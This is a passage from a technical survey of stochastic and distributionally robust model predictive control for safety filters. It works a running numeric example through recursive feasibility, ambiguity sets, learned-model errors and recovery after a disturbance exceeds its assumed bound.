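A one-step filter that always starts from the measured state must keep 1.2x + u ≤ 10 − 1.645 × 0.5 = 9.18 to hold the next state below 10 with 95 per cent probability. If x is above 10.98, even full correction (u = −4) is not enough. A controller that always keeps 1.2x + u at 9.18 will land above 10.98 about once in 6,500 steps, so the filter has almost an 80 per cent chance of becoming infeasible at least once in 10,000 steps.

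Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2018) state in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* that, with unbounded disturbances, one cannot in general guarantee both that the MPC problem always has a solution and that the constraints are met at every time step.

The oldest remedy is to assume that disturbances are bounded and tighten the constraints enough that the problem stays solvable after any disturbance within the bound. Knaup and Tsiotras (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems*, report that most papers on the subject do this, often by truncating a normal distribution, and that the result is essentially robust MPC. In the running example, real disturbances exceed a cutoff of two standard deviations on about 4.6 per cent of steps. A cutoff of four reduces this to about one step in 16,000, but gives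 the worst-case tube a radius of 4.

### Indirect feedback

In *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback*, Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) keep the noise out of the constraints altogether.

1. At the start, it sets the planned state z equal to the measured state x.
2. At each later step, it starts the new plan from the state that the previous plan predicted, not from the measured one.
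3. It applies the tightened constraints to z alone, and uses the measured state only in the objective.
4. As in tube MPC, it applies the action v + K(x − z).

The shifted plan from the previous step is then always valid, because no disturbance enters the constrained part of the problem. The deviation follows e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w whatever the optimiser chooses, so the designer can calculate its distribution in advance. Hewing and colleagues use this distribution to compute *probabilistic reachable sets*, which contain the deviation at a given time with at least the required probability. The margin of 0.95 above is a one-dimensional example. The method does not require the disturbances to be independent or have zero mean, but the designer must know the mean and covariance of the whole disturbance sequence. In one of their simulations, the disturbance is the temperature outside a building, which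 is strongly correlated from hour to hour.

Suppose the plan in the running example holds z at 9 and a gust pushes the real state x to 12. The planner continues from 9, where a plan still exists. Holding z there takes v = −1.8, and the feedback adds −0.7 × 3 = −2.1, so the applied action is −3.9. At x = 13, the same rule gives −4.6, which is more than the actuator can deliver. The guarantee assumes that the system receives the full feedback action, but with unbounded noise, linear feedback will sometimes exceed any fixed limit. Many stochastic schemes therefore treat input limits as chance constraints too, which allows occasional violations that a real actuator cannot produce. An auditor should check what the proof assumes when the actuator saturates.

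Hewing and colleagues tested the method on a simulated mass whose speed had to stay within a limit with 80 per cent probability. Over 1,000 runs, the violation rate did not exceed 8 per cent at any step, against the permitted 20. The average cost was 7.76, compared with 7.71 for a scheme that starts from the measured state whenever possible and 10.41 for a version that left the measured state out of the objective as well.

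A safety filter benefits less from this kind of feedback than an ordinary controller does. An ordinary controller's objective penalises the real state's distance from its target, so the optimiser changes the plan to bring the state back. A filter's objective only penalises deviation from the proposed action, so it does not favour a return to safer states.

*Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) builds on this method, and *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (2026) extends it to uncertain distributions.

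### Other ways to keep the problem solvable

Köhler and Zeilinger (2022), in *Recursively feasible stochastic predictive control using an interpolating initial state constraint*, let the optimiser choose the starting point of the plan anywhere between the old prediction and the new measurement:

z₀ = (1 − λ) × predicted state + λ × measured state, with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1.

Setting λ = 0 always gives a valid plan, so the problem stays solvable. A larger λ lets the plan depend on the measurement. Indirect feedback is the special case in which λ is always 0. *Data-driven Stochastic Output-Feedback Predictive Control* (2022) applies the same idea to predictive control built directly on recorded data.

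This freedom makes the deviation depend on the optimiser's choices, so the proof needs more premises. The noise must be *unimodal* in a sense that covers normal and uniform distributions, and the sets used for tightening must be convex and symmetric about zero. The running example shows why symmetry matters. Suppose an aggressive controller resets the plan to the measured state whenever the state is below the plan, and otherwise keeps the old plan. This removes only the negative deviations, so a one-sided margin of 0.95 would fail on between 6 and 7 per cent of steps instead of 5. The theorem requires a symmetric margin, which is 1.13 in this example.

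Yan and colleagues change the constraint itself. They limit a *discounted* sum of violation probabilities,

Σ γᵏ Pr(violation at step k) ≤ budget, with 0 < γ < 1,

in which later steps count for less. After each disturbance, they recalculate the budget so that the shifted plan still satisfies it. They prove that the original budget holds as seen from the start, using only the mean and covariance of the noise. In their example, γ is 0.9 and the budget is 3.5, while the estimated sum over 1,000 simulations was about 0.83. They attribute the gap to the conservatism of Chebyshev's inequality. However, a budget of 3.5 permits a great deal. A system that was safe for the first ten steps and broke the constraint at every step after that would have a sum of 3.49, and would pass. A discounted budget therefore suits tasks where only the near future matters, and is a poor basis for a filter that must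 protect a machine indefinitely.

For nonlinear systems, the deviation depends on where the plan goes, so Hewing and colleagues' calculation no longer applies. Köhler and Zeilinger (2024), in *Predictive control for nonlinear stochastic systems*, replace it with a contraction condition on the average deviation. If V measures the squared distance between the real and planned states, they require

E[V⁺] ≤ ρV + w̄,

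where E denotes the expected value, ρ < 1 is the contraction rate and w̄ comes from a bound on the noise covariance. The expected value of V then never exceeds w̄/(1 − ρ). Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, turns this into a set that contains the real state with probability p:

V ≤ w̄ / ((1 − ρ)(1 − p)).

In the running example, ρ = 0.25 and w̄ = 0.25, so with p = 0.95 the deviation stays within 2.58, the same margin that Chebyshev's inequality gives. This bound requires that the dynamics are known exactly, the noise is independent and zero-mean, the covariance bound is valid, and contraction holds at every state and permitted action. It does not depend on the shape of the noise distribution.

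The simulation modelled a chain of three masses with springs, dampers and friction. The noise was zero 99.95 per cent of the time and very large otherwise. Methods that rely on a worst-case noise bound had no solution because the rare disturbances were too large. The new scheme violated the constraints with a probability of at most 0.17 per cent at any step, while the permitted limit was 5 per cent. In a separate test, the squared prediction error was about 50 times larger with a strong periodic input than with no input. A margin tuned on weak inputs could therefore be far too small for strong ones.

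| Remedy | Additional premise | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tightening for bounded support | A valid worst-case bound on the noise | Each step; solvable after every disturbance within the bound |
| Indirect feedback (Hewing and colleagues) | Linear dynamics; known mean and covariance of the noise sequence | Each step, as seen from the start |
| Interpolated start (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2022) | Linear dynamics; independent, unimodal noise; symmetric sets | Each step, as seen from the start |
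| Discounted budget (Yan and colleagues) | Linear dynamics; independent noise with known covariance | A weighted sum that largely ignores the far future |
| Nonlinear scheme (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2024) | Contraction everywhere; a covariance bound | Each step, as seen from the start |

### As seen from the start, or from the latest measurement?

A probability "as seen from the start" is an average over all the runs that could follow from the initial state. In runs with severe disturbances, the actual risk may be much higher than the stated one. Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene object to guarantees of this kind in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (2025). They compare them to telling a driver with a flat tyre that the chance of a puncture was low at the start of the journey.

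They also find the methods inconsistent. Indirect feedback and related methods require the problem to have a solution from the real state at the start. If the system later reaches a state with no solution, the planner continues from a fictitious state that has one, so the same real state is unacceptable at step 0 but acceptable at step 50. Knaup and Tsiotras similarly object that indirect feedback does not use the latest measurement in the constraints. However, in their own feasibility theorem, each plan also starts from the previously predicted mean and covariance.

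The case for indirect feedback is that a guarantee from the measured state is sometimes impossible. If x = 12 in the running example, full correction gives a predicted next state of 10.4, and the actual next state has about a 79 per cent probability of exceeding 10. No controller can meet the 95 per cent requirement from there. Hewing and colleagues add that imposing the requirement afresh from each measured state can be overly conservative. The probability from the start is also useful to someone approving a design, because it gives the share of future runs that will break the limit at any given step.

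Fiacchini and colleagues accept that the original limit sometimes cannot be met, and conclude that the controller should then relax it as little as possible. Their planner always starts from the measured state and may enlarge the state and input constraints by factors of at least 1, at a heavy penalty. At x = 12, with the actuator limit kept fixed, the smallest relaxation would raise the state limit to 11.22, and the next state would stay within that limit with 95 per cent probability. The action would be −4, close to the −3.9 from indirect feedback, so the two approaches differ much more in their guarantees than in their actions here.

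Under stated conditions, Fiacchini and colleagues prove that, on average, the relaxation needed by the shifted plan does not grow and the relaxation eventually disappears. These results allow large relaxations in individual runs. While a relaxation is in force, the guarantee applies to the enlarged limits and does not bound how often the system breaks the original ones.

The new controller was compared with an older method that starts from the measured state when possible and from the old prediction otherwise. The older method is related to indirect feedback but is not the same. Each test simulated a mass with position, speed and force limits in 1,000 runs of ten steps. Far from the limits, the average costs were almost equal, at 2,951 for the new controller and 2,956 for the older one. Near the edge of the region where the older method works, the new controller's cost was 8,584 against 11,085,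 about 23 per cent lower. From a start slightly beyond that edge, the older method had no solution, while the new one brought the mass back.

Those comparisons measured cost but not how often violations occurred, and they put no limit on the first action of each plan. From the start beyond the edge, this version exceeded the actuator's limit. Imposing a hard limit on the first action raised the average cost from 9,999 to 15,460, and Fiacchini and colleagues acknowledge that recursive feasibility and their probability estimates no longer hold under that limit. The flat-tyre argument is therefore stronger than the guarantee meant to replace it when a machine has a real actuator limit.

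Hewing and colleagues had already tested a partial answer in a simulation where the actuator was only a fifth as strong as the model assumed. With plain indirect feedback, the highest violation rate rose to 19.8 per cent, just under the permitted 20. The scheme that used the measured state in the constraints kept it to 11.0 per cent, but its cost was 60 per cent higher. Adding a penalty for predicted violations to the objective of indirect feedback gave 11.3 per cent at a cost 28 per cent higher. The original theorem still holds with this penalty, because the constraints do not change. The penalty also adds an incentive to return to safer states, which a safety filter's objective otherwise lacks.

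*Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (Teutsch and Leibold, 2026) combines the two positions by conditioning its probabilities on the most recent measured state from which the planning problem had a solution. These probabilities are more informative than ones conditioned on the initial state, but if a severe gust leaves the problem without a solution, they still describe the situation before the gust.

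### What a learned model changes

All the calculations above treat the disturbance as noise around a correct model. A learned model's errors are usually biased, correlated and state-dependent, and any of these properties can invalidate the margin of 0.95 in the running example.

- **Bias:** if the model also misses a constant push of 0.3, the deviation settles around 0.6 instead of zero, and breaches the margin about 27 per cent of the time.
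- **Correlation:** if the disturbance keeps its standard deviation of 0.5 but successive values have a correlation of 0.9, the feedback has less chance to average them out. The deviation's standard deviation rises to 0.94, and the breach rate to about 16 per cent. A test that measured only the spread of one-step errors would miss this.
- **State dependence:** if the real coefficient is 1.3 instead of 1.2, a plan that holds z at 9.05 brings the real state to an average of 11.3. The system then exceeds its limit at about 98 per cent of steps, even if the actuator never saturates.

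Treating the model error as extra noise does not solve the last problem. Over test states spread evenly from −10 to 10, the error 0.1x has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.58, so it looks like harmless noise. Combining it with the real noise gives a total standard deviation of 0.76 and a margin of 1.45. A plan held at the new limit of 8.55 would still break the constraint at about 86 per cent of steps, because the error near the limit always pushes the state in the same direction.

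*Stochastic MPC with robustness to bounded parametric uncertainty* (Arcari, Iannelli and colleagues, 2022) treats parameter error and noise separately. It puts a worst-case tube around the plan to cover every possible value of the unknown parameters, and adds a probabilistic margin for the noise that is valid for all those values. In the running example, with a coefficient anywhere from 1.1 to 1.3, the tube's radius is a quarter of the planned state's magnitude |z|, as in the earlier parametric calculation. The noise margin rises to 1.03, because a deviation may keep as much as 0.6 of its size from one step to the next. The plan must satisfy 1.25|z| + 1.03 ≤ 10, so |z| can be at most about 7.2. With the real coefficient of 1.3, the violation rate at that limit is 5 per cent, as intended.

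The guarantee again depends on a bound on model error, here a known set that contains the true parameters, and on a feedback gain that stabilises the system for every parameter in that set. Teutsch and Leibold make similar assumptions for a linear model identified from recorded inputs and outputs. If unbounded noise in the recordings means that no parameter set is certain to contain the true parameters, they suggest using a confidence set instead. An auditor must then add the separate risk that this set misses the true parameters to the controller's allowed violation probability.

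## Distributionally robust MPC when the distribution is itself estimated

The margin of 0.95 in the running example assumes that the disturbance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. In practice an engineer estimates the distribution from data, and an error in its shape or spread makes the margin wrong. *Distributionally robust* MPC replaces the single distribution with an ambiguity set, a set of distributions assumed to contain the true one. The planner requires every constraint to hold under every distribution in the set.

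Suppose the engineer trusts the mean of zero and the standard deviation of 0.5 but not the normal shape. With the feedback gain of 0.7, the deviation from the plan still settles to a standard deviation s of 0.577. Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's, limits the chance that a variable exceeds its mean by t or more to s²/(s² + t²). Setting this to 0.05 gives a margin of

t = √19 × 0.577 = 2.52,

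so the plan's limit falls from 9.05 to 7.48. The worst-case tube for |w| ≤ 1 allowed 8. The new limit is stricter because the ambiguity set contains distributions with rare disturbances much larger than 1. It is also somewhat stricter than necessary. Cantelli's inequality is exact only for a variable that takes just two values, and a sum of many independent disturbances cannot have that distribution.

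### Four kinds of ambiguity set

Many of these schemes limit the *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) instead of the probability of a violation. At a level of 5 per cent, CVaR is the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. If that average is within the limit, at most 5 per cent of outcomes can exceed the limit. A CVaR limit is stricter than a chance constraint because it also depends on how large the violations are.

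**Fixed mean and covariance.** The ambiguity set contains every distribution with the stated mean and covariance, whatever its shape. The designer has to establish only those two quantities, but both must be correct.

**Gelbrich balls** allow for errors in both. For a single variable, the Gelbrich distance between two distributions is

√((difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²).

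A ball of radius 0.1 around a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 includes distributions with a mean of 0.1 or a standard deviation of 0.6, but not both. *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* gives the margin for such a ball as the fixed-moment margin plus ρ/√ε, where ρ is the radius for the deviation and ε is the permitted risk. In the running example, each past disturbance adds to the radius and the feedback halves its contribution at every step, so ρ = 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.2. With ε = 0.05, the extra margin is 0.89 and the plan's limit falls to 6.59. Adding the radii is cautious, since in one dimension a direct calculation over the same set of disturbances gives a total margin of 3.06 instead of 3.41.

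**Wasserstein balls** limit how far probability must move to turn the distribution at the centre into another. The type-1 distance is the smallest possible average distance moved, and type 2 uses the root mean square instead. The centre can be the recorded data, with equal probability on each sample. A type-1 radius of r allows 5 per cent of the probability to move by r/0.05, or 20r, and a type-2 radius of r allows it to move by r/√0.05, or about 4.5r. Even a small type-1 radius therefore matters when the permitted risk is low. A Wasserstein ball restricts the whole distribution, including its shape, so it is smaller than a Gelbrich ball with the same centre and radius.

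**Total-variation balls** limit the difference in the probability of any one event. If the radius for the deviation is 0.03 and the designer plans for a 2 per cent risk under the assumed distribution, the true risk is at most 5 per cent. A ball around the one-step disturbance gives a much weaker guarantee. With a radius of 0.01, one disturbance in a hundred may be arbitrarily large and affect the state for arbitrarily many steps, so no finite margin is enough unless the disturbances are bounded. The ball cannot be centred on recorded samples, because the total-variation distance between a finite set of points and a continuous distribution is always 1, the maximum.

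| Ambiguity set in the running example | What the designer must justify | Margin | Plan's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One normal distribution | Mean, spread and shape | 0.95 | 9.05 |
| Total variation, radius 0.03 around the deviation's normal distribution | No event's probability is wrong by more than 0.03 | 1.19 | 8.81 |
| Type-2 Wasserstein, radius 0.1 around the disturbance's normal distribution (CVaR limit) | The whole distribution is within 0.1 | 2.09 | 7.91 |
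| Fixed mean and covariance | Mean and spread | 2.52 | 7.48 |
| Gelbrich, radius 0.1 | Mean and spread are jointly within 0.1 | 3.41 | 6.59 |

The Gelbrich and Wasserstein rows also assume that successive disturbances are independent.

### Choosing the radius

A *concentration theorem* states how close an estimate from N samples is likely to be to the truth. Mark and Liu (2022), in *Recursively Feasible Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Additive Disturbances*, use one to size a set of zero-mean distributions whose covariance is at most κ times the sample covariance. The factor is κ = 1/(1 − γ), with

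γ = c₁(√(32c₂/N) + 2c₂/N).

Here c₁ is larger when the distribution has heavier tails, and c₂ grows with the required confidence and roughly in proportion to the number of disturbance components. The factor √κ multiplies every margin.

In their example, with two components, normal noise and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem requires at least 516 samples, which is only enough to bring γ below 1 and make κ finite. With 517 samples, κ is about 550 and the margins are more than 23 times as large as with a known covariance. The running example requires at least 347 samples. If its sample standard deviation is exactly 0.5, the margin is 9.4 with 400 samples, 3.9 with 1,000 and 2.8 with 10,000, compared with 2.52 for a known variance.

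For a drone with 12 disturbance components, the minimum rises to more than 2,100 samples. Doubling the constant that describes the tails nearly quadruples this minimum. The theorem also requires sub-Gaussian tails and a known mean of zero. The ambiguity set contains distributions with much heavier tails, but the theorem does not show that the set is large enough if the true distribution is one of these.

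Mark and Liu simulated normally distributed noise with a constraint that had to hold 70 per cent of the time. It held in every run with 520 samples, in 99.25 per cent of runs with 800 and in 86 per cent with a million. Even with a million samples, the rate is well above the required 70 per cent because the controller still allows for every possible shape of the noise distribution.

The radius needed for a Wasserstein ball around raw data depends much more strongly on dimension. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (Chen and Doerschel, 2026) centres its ball on 15 recorded disturbance trajectories, each with two disturbances over four steps, or eight numbers. If the true trajectories were spread evenly over an eight-dimensional cube with sides of 1, the average distance from a new trajectory to the nearest of 15 samples would be at least 0.32,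 measured by the largest difference in any coordinate. A ball with a smaller radius could not contain the true distribution. Reducing this minimum radius to 0.05 would take about 39 million trajectories.

A planner can be safe even if the ball misses the true distribution, as long as the planner overestimates the risk for the constraints that matter. Designers can therefore choose a smaller radius by *cross-validation*. They build the ball from part of the data, test the controller on the rest, and keep the smallest radius that meets the violation target. The concentration theorem then no longer applies, and the result describes only the test cases. A guarantee requires fresh runs with the chosen radius, as when calibrating error bounds on held-out data.

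The 2026 schemes mostly leave the choice of radius unjustified. Chen and Doerschel set a radius of 0.008 without deriving it from a theorem, and the Gelbrich paper prescribes 0.006 and leaves a data-driven choice to future work. These radii mean little without their units, because a Gelbrich distance for a drone adds squared errors in metres, radians and metres per second. Rescaling one variable therefore changes which distributions the ball contains.

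### Keeping the planning problem solvable

An ambiguity set does not by itself give recursive feasibility, because it may contain distributions with unbounded disturbances.

One remedy is to assume that disturbances lie in a bounded set W. In *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control*, McAllister and Mohajerin Esfahani (2024) require every plan to satisfy its constraints for every disturbance in W and to end in a robustly invariant terminal set. The shifted-plan proof then works as in robust MPC. Their ambiguity set affects only the cost that the planner minimises, so safety depends on W and not on the radius of the ambiguity set.

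Chen and Doerschel also assume bounded disturbances, but they keep chance constraints on the state. A bounded set is not enough in this case, because the original plan meets those constraints only on average over the next disturbance. After an unlucky disturbance, the rest of the plan may carry too much risk. They therefore require the later chance constraints to hold whatever the first disturbance is. The shifted plan then satisfies the original constraints at the next step, but it may violate the added ones. To fix this, they add constraints that allow for any first two disturbances, then any first three, and so on until the end of the horizon, where the terminal set is already safe for every disturbance. Chen and Doerschel acknowledge that the extra constraints greatly increase the computation.

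The Gelbrich controller uses indirect feedback, so its shifted plan always remains valid. The feasibility proof covers every disturbance sequence, including those from distributions outside the ambiguity set.

Mark and Liu use Köhler and Zeilinger's interpolated starting point but do not assume the unimodal noise and symmetric sets that the earlier guarantee needed. They argue that the constraint holds with the stated probability, conditioned on the last step at which the plan started from the measured state. They make this argument in a remark, without a separate theorem, so an auditor should ask for a proof.

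*Distributionally robust two-stage model predictive control* (Zheng, Huang and Zhu, 2026) allows the planner to violate state constraints at a penalty, so the problem has a solution at every step as long as the input constraints allow one. This kind of feasibility has little value for a safety filter, since a solution may violate the state constraints.

### Closed-loop results and simulations

McAllister and Mohajerin Esfahani study the long-run performance of MPC that plans against the worst distribution in a set. They use a Gelbrich ball of zero-mean distributions and a quadratic cost. Their first theorem gives an upper bound on the long-run average cost for every distribution in the ball, and this bound increases with the size of the ball.

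Another of their theorems shows that the ambiguity set often makes no difference to the long-run average cost. A common design takes the terminal cost from the Riccati equation, which gives the best linear controller for the system without constraints. If the resting point is well inside the constraints and the disturbances are independent, identically distributed and sometimes very small, the state eventually enters the terminal set and stays there. From then on, the planner applies that linear controller whatever the ambiguity set. Robust, stochastic and distributionally robust MPC therefore all have the same long-run average cost, even if the stochastic version uses the wrong covariance.

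The ball of distributions can affect performance when the resting point lies on a constraint. In a two-state simulation, one input had a resting value of zero and could not be negative. The true covariance differed from the assumed one in a direction chosen to raise the cost. The distributionally robust controller had the lowest average cost, followed by the stochastic and then the robust one. Across the radii tested, the cost was lowest at about 0.11, roughly 13 per cent below its value at 0.01. It rose at larger radii and levelled off near a radius of 1.

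These results matter little for a safety filter because its objective does not include the expected cost of disturbances. An ambiguity set helps a filter only where the set determines the constraint margins.

The Gelbrich paper tests that use with a simulated quadrotor, which flies into the corner between a wall and the floor while a steady wind, absent from the assumed distribution, pushes it towards both. The permitted risk is 20 per cent. When the true distribution had its mean and covariance on the edge of the ball and heavier tails than a normal distribution, the new controller kept a margin of 0.45 metres from the wall, compared with 0.10 metres for plain indirect feedback. After four seconds, none of the new controller's 2,000 trajectories was beyond the wall, while about 12 per cent of those under plain indirect feedback were at any given time. Plain indirect feedback broke its CVaR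 limit in this test but still met the 20 per cent chance constraint, because its highest violation rate was 14 per cent.

The new controller's average cost was 17 to 18 per cent higher. A controller that knew the true mean and covariance also met the CVaR limit, but its cost was less than 2 per cent higher. Better data can therefore meet the limit at a much lower cost than a larger ambiguity ball. Another version widened only the assumed covariance, and it broke the CVaR limit when the wind was strongest because the wider spread did not make up for the bias it ignored.

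Chen and Doerschel simulated an engine without spark ignition, whose combustion timing had to stay within a permitted range. Their controller optimises the feedback along with the plan, as Leeman and colleagues' does. Over 60 runs, combustion came too late in 1.52 per cent of samples and too early in 0.99 per cent. With a tube controller that used fixed feedback and the same Wasserstein ball, it came too late in 2.07 per cent and too early in 0.77 per cent. Both controllers stayed well below the permitted 10 per cent.

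### Residuals that depend on the state

Most of these guarantees assume that the disturbances are independent and identically distributed, but a learned model's *residuals*, the differences between real and predicted next states, usually are not. Chen and Doerschel initially allow the distribution to change over time, and their engine data include model mismatch, but their analysis assumes identically distributed, zero-mean disturbances. Zheng and colleagues let the mean and covariance vary but still require independence between steps.

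In the running example, suppose the real coefficient is 1.3 and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. The engineer has measured the noise correctly and holds the plan at 7.48, the limit that covers every shape of distribution. The model error of 0.1x pushes the real state to an average of 9.35, with a standard deviation of 0.625 under feedback. The state therefore exceeds 10 about 15 per cent of the time, three times the permitted rate.

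The engineer might instead treat the model error as extra noise, which gave a pooled standard deviation of 0.76 in the previous section. The fixed-moment margin then grows to 3.84 and the plan's limit falls to 6.16. With normal noise, violations at that limit occur in about one step in 9,000, because the allowance for the noise's unknown shape happens to cover the bias. The guarantee still fails, because Cantelli's inequality allows a violation rate of up to 6.8 per cent for noise of another shape with the same variance.

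A larger ball does not solve the problem either. The mean residual reaches 1 at x = 10, and a Gelbrich ball of radius 1 requires a margin of 11.5, which exceeds the limit.

If the true distribution lies outside the ambiguity set, which guarantees still hold depends on the scheme. The Gelbrich controller's planning problem stays solvable. McAllister and Mohajerin Esfahani's also stays solvable if the disturbance remains in W, and its hard constraints then hold too, because they never depended on the distribution. The probabilistic guarantees no longer hold as stated, but for a Gelbrich ball they weaken gradually if the disturbances are still independent and identically distributed. In the running example, if the true mean and spread are 0.05 outside the ball, the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes exceeds the limit by at most 0.45.

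A controller can do well in simulation even when the true distribution lies outside the ambiguity set. Zheng and colleagues assume that it lies inside, and they test a radius of 0.01 around ten sampled trajectories of six numbers each. But when the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, the top of their tested range, the true distribution is at least 0.7 from any ten-point distribution in their measure of distance, so it is outside the set. Their simulated system still stayed near its target under this noise, with occasional constraint violations. These results are evidence about how the controller behaves when the theorem's premise is false.

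Mark and Liu tested a smaller departure by multiplying the noise covariance by six for a single step. The constraint then held in 68.8 per cent of runs, just under the required 70. Adding a penalty that favoured starting the plan from the measured state raised this to between 73 and 75 per cent.

Dependence on the state is less harmful when it affects only the spread of the noise. The variance calculation behind the 2.52 margin requires only that the noise average zero given the past and that its variance never exceed 0.25, so the noise need not be independent. The set is an inefficient way to cover bias, which a worst-case tube can handle separately, as in the scheme by Arcari and colleagues. For a real coefficient between 1.1 and 1.3, that scheme's margin for normal noise was 1.03. Covering noise of any shape raises the margin to √19 × 0.625 = 2.72, which lowers the limit on |z| from about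 7.2 to 5.8. This limit is stricter than the 6.16 from pooled residuals, but it holds for every noise distribution that meets the two conditions, provided that the bound on the coefficient is correct.

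## What happens when a disturbance exceeds its assumed bound

Suppose the designer of the running example has bounded the model error at 1, but the real coefficient is 1.35 instead of 1.3. The error is then 0.15x, which reaches 1.5 at the state limit. It exceeds the bound when |x| is above 6.67, so none of the proofs in the earlier sections cover this system near its limits.

### From a false premise to an infeasible problem

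Suppose the tube controller's plan holds z at 8. The applied action is 4 − 0.7x, as before, so the real system follows

x⁺ = 1.35x + 4 − 0.7x = 0.65x + 4.

| Step | State | Model error that led to it | Deviation from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 9.98 | 1.38 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 10.49 | 1.50 | 2.49 |
| *Assumed or required limit* | *10* | *1* | *2* |

The disturbance already exceeds its assumed bound at step 1, but for two steps the deviation stays within the tube's radius of 2 and the filter still finds valid plans. At step 3 the state leaves the tube and crosses its limit. A valid plan must start within 2 of the measured state, so it can start no lower than 8.49, but the tightened constraint requires |z| ≤ 8. No plan meets both conditions, including the shifted plan, which starts at 8, so the solver returns an infeasible status.

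Recursive feasibility is now lost, and the theorem has no conclusion about what follows, because it assumed that every disturbance lies in W.

If the software holds the plan at 8 and keeps the feedback running, the state continues to 10.82, then 11.03, and settles near 11.43. The action there is −4, the most the actuator can deliver, so even a slight further push upwards would put the state beyond recovery.

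### Harmless, temporary and unrecoverable

A disturbance can exceed its assumed bound without doing harm. If the bound is 1 and a gust of 3 hits the system at x = 0, the state moves to 3. The filter finds a new plan from there because the state started far from its limits.

Other disturbances that exceed the bound cause a temporary violation. From x = 10.49, full correction takes the real system to 10.16 and then to 9.71, back within the limit. The designer must have provided for this response separately, because the planning problem has no solution at 10.49.

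In the worst case, no permitted action brings the state back. With the real coefficient of 1.35, full correction reduces x only if x is below 4/0.35, or about 11.43. The model's coefficient of 1.2 puts this boundary at 4/0.2 = 20. From x = 12, the model predicts that full correction leads to 10.4 and then 8.48, but the real state goes to 12.2 and then 12.47, and keeps growing. An engineer therefore needs some knowledge of the real dynamics outside the normal operating range to tell a temporary violation from a permanent one.

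### Reusing the old backup plan

The simplest response is to keep following the last valid plan, as the linear tube filter described earlier does when it cannot find a new one. Suppose the model is exact and a single gust of 3 pushes the state from 8 to 11. With feedback, the stored plan brings the state to 9.5 and then 8.75, so the violation lasts one step. Without feedback, the stored action of −1.6 takes the state to 11.6 and then 12.32, and it keeps growing. In the 1.35 case, the error persists, and the stored plan with feedback leads to 11.43.

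When the stored plan runs out, the state may still be outside the terminal set, where nobody has shown the backup controller to be safe. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* reports that its fallback, emergency braking, can violate the robust constraint it is meant to protect. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a single fault in sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the filter's decision and its fallback.

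### Soft constraints

The planner softens a limit by adding a *slack variable*, which measures how far the plan exceeds that limit, and penalising the slack. Limits on the action usually stay hard because they are physical.

In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger describe a simple safety filter with soft constraints. The filter first finds the smallest total slack that any plan needs. It then considers only plans that need no more than this amount and chooses the action closest to the proposed one. If the terminal constraint is also soft, the problem always has a solution.

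Even if the filter's optimization has a solution at every step, the system may never return to safety. For example, someone may push a robot into a permitted area, with a forbidden strip between the robot and its terminal set. Every plan must then cross the strip. Crossing in five steps needs the same total slack as crossing in four, so each new plan may again put the crossing five steps away. In general, shifting the old plan by one step can leave the total slack unchanged, so the total slack is not guaranteed to decrease.

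### Predictive control barrier functions

Wabersich and Zeilinger solve this problem with two changes. They tighten each limit by an amount that grows along the plan, so crossing a limit by the same amount requires more slack later in the plan. They also replace the terminal set with a control barrier function defined on a larger region around it. If a plan ends outside the terminal set but inside that region, some permitted action reduces the function's value.

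With a large enough weight on the terminal slack, the smallest total slack falls at every step. This total is a barrier function, called a *predictive control barrier function*. It is zero at states where some plan satisfies all the tightened constraints, and the system converges to the set of those states. The proof assumes an exact model, a starting state within a stated recovery domain and no further disturbances.

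The simulations covered an unstable two-state system and a car travelling at about 5 metres per second that had to stay within 2 metres of a centre line. All the runs shown started at the edge of the recovery domain and returned to the safe set.

A machine that has just been hit by one unexpected disturbance will probably be hit by others. *A multiobjective approach to robust predictive control barrier functions for discrete-time systems* (Didier and Zeilinger, 2025) therefore adds a tube. After a disturbance outside W, its controller brings the state back for every later sequence of disturbances inside W. In the running example, the tube leaves 2.6 of the input for the plan, which is enough to bring the planned state z back only if z is below 2.6/0.2 = 13. The real state can be up to 2 higher than z, so the recovery domain cannot extend beyond 15. If the real coefficient is 1.35, the guarantee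 does not apply even inside that domain, because the model error exceeds the bound of 1 at every state above 6.67.

The original method minimises the slack at every step, which leaves the filter little freedom to follow the proposed action. Didier and Zeilinger require only that the slack fall by a chosen fraction of the reduction the shifted plan would achieve, so the system returns more slowly but the filter interferes less. Their version solves one optimisation problem per step instead of two.

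Barrier-function filters that don't compute a plan can recover similarly. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, prove that their filter eventually returns the state to an invariant set, again for bounded disturbances. *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds a stabilising condition that applies only when the aircraft is outside its safe set. In simulations with disturbances and wrong model parameters, the standard filter failed to keep the aircraft within its limits. The extended filter also let the aircraft cross them at first, but then brought it back. This recovery works only while the control surfaces have enough authority left.

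A filter can also end up using its backup controller permanently. In *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026), this happens if the filter's prediction window shrinks to zero and the designer has not added a separate mechanism to restore it. The paper's simulations suggest that this is unlikely.

### Guarantees that weaken gradually

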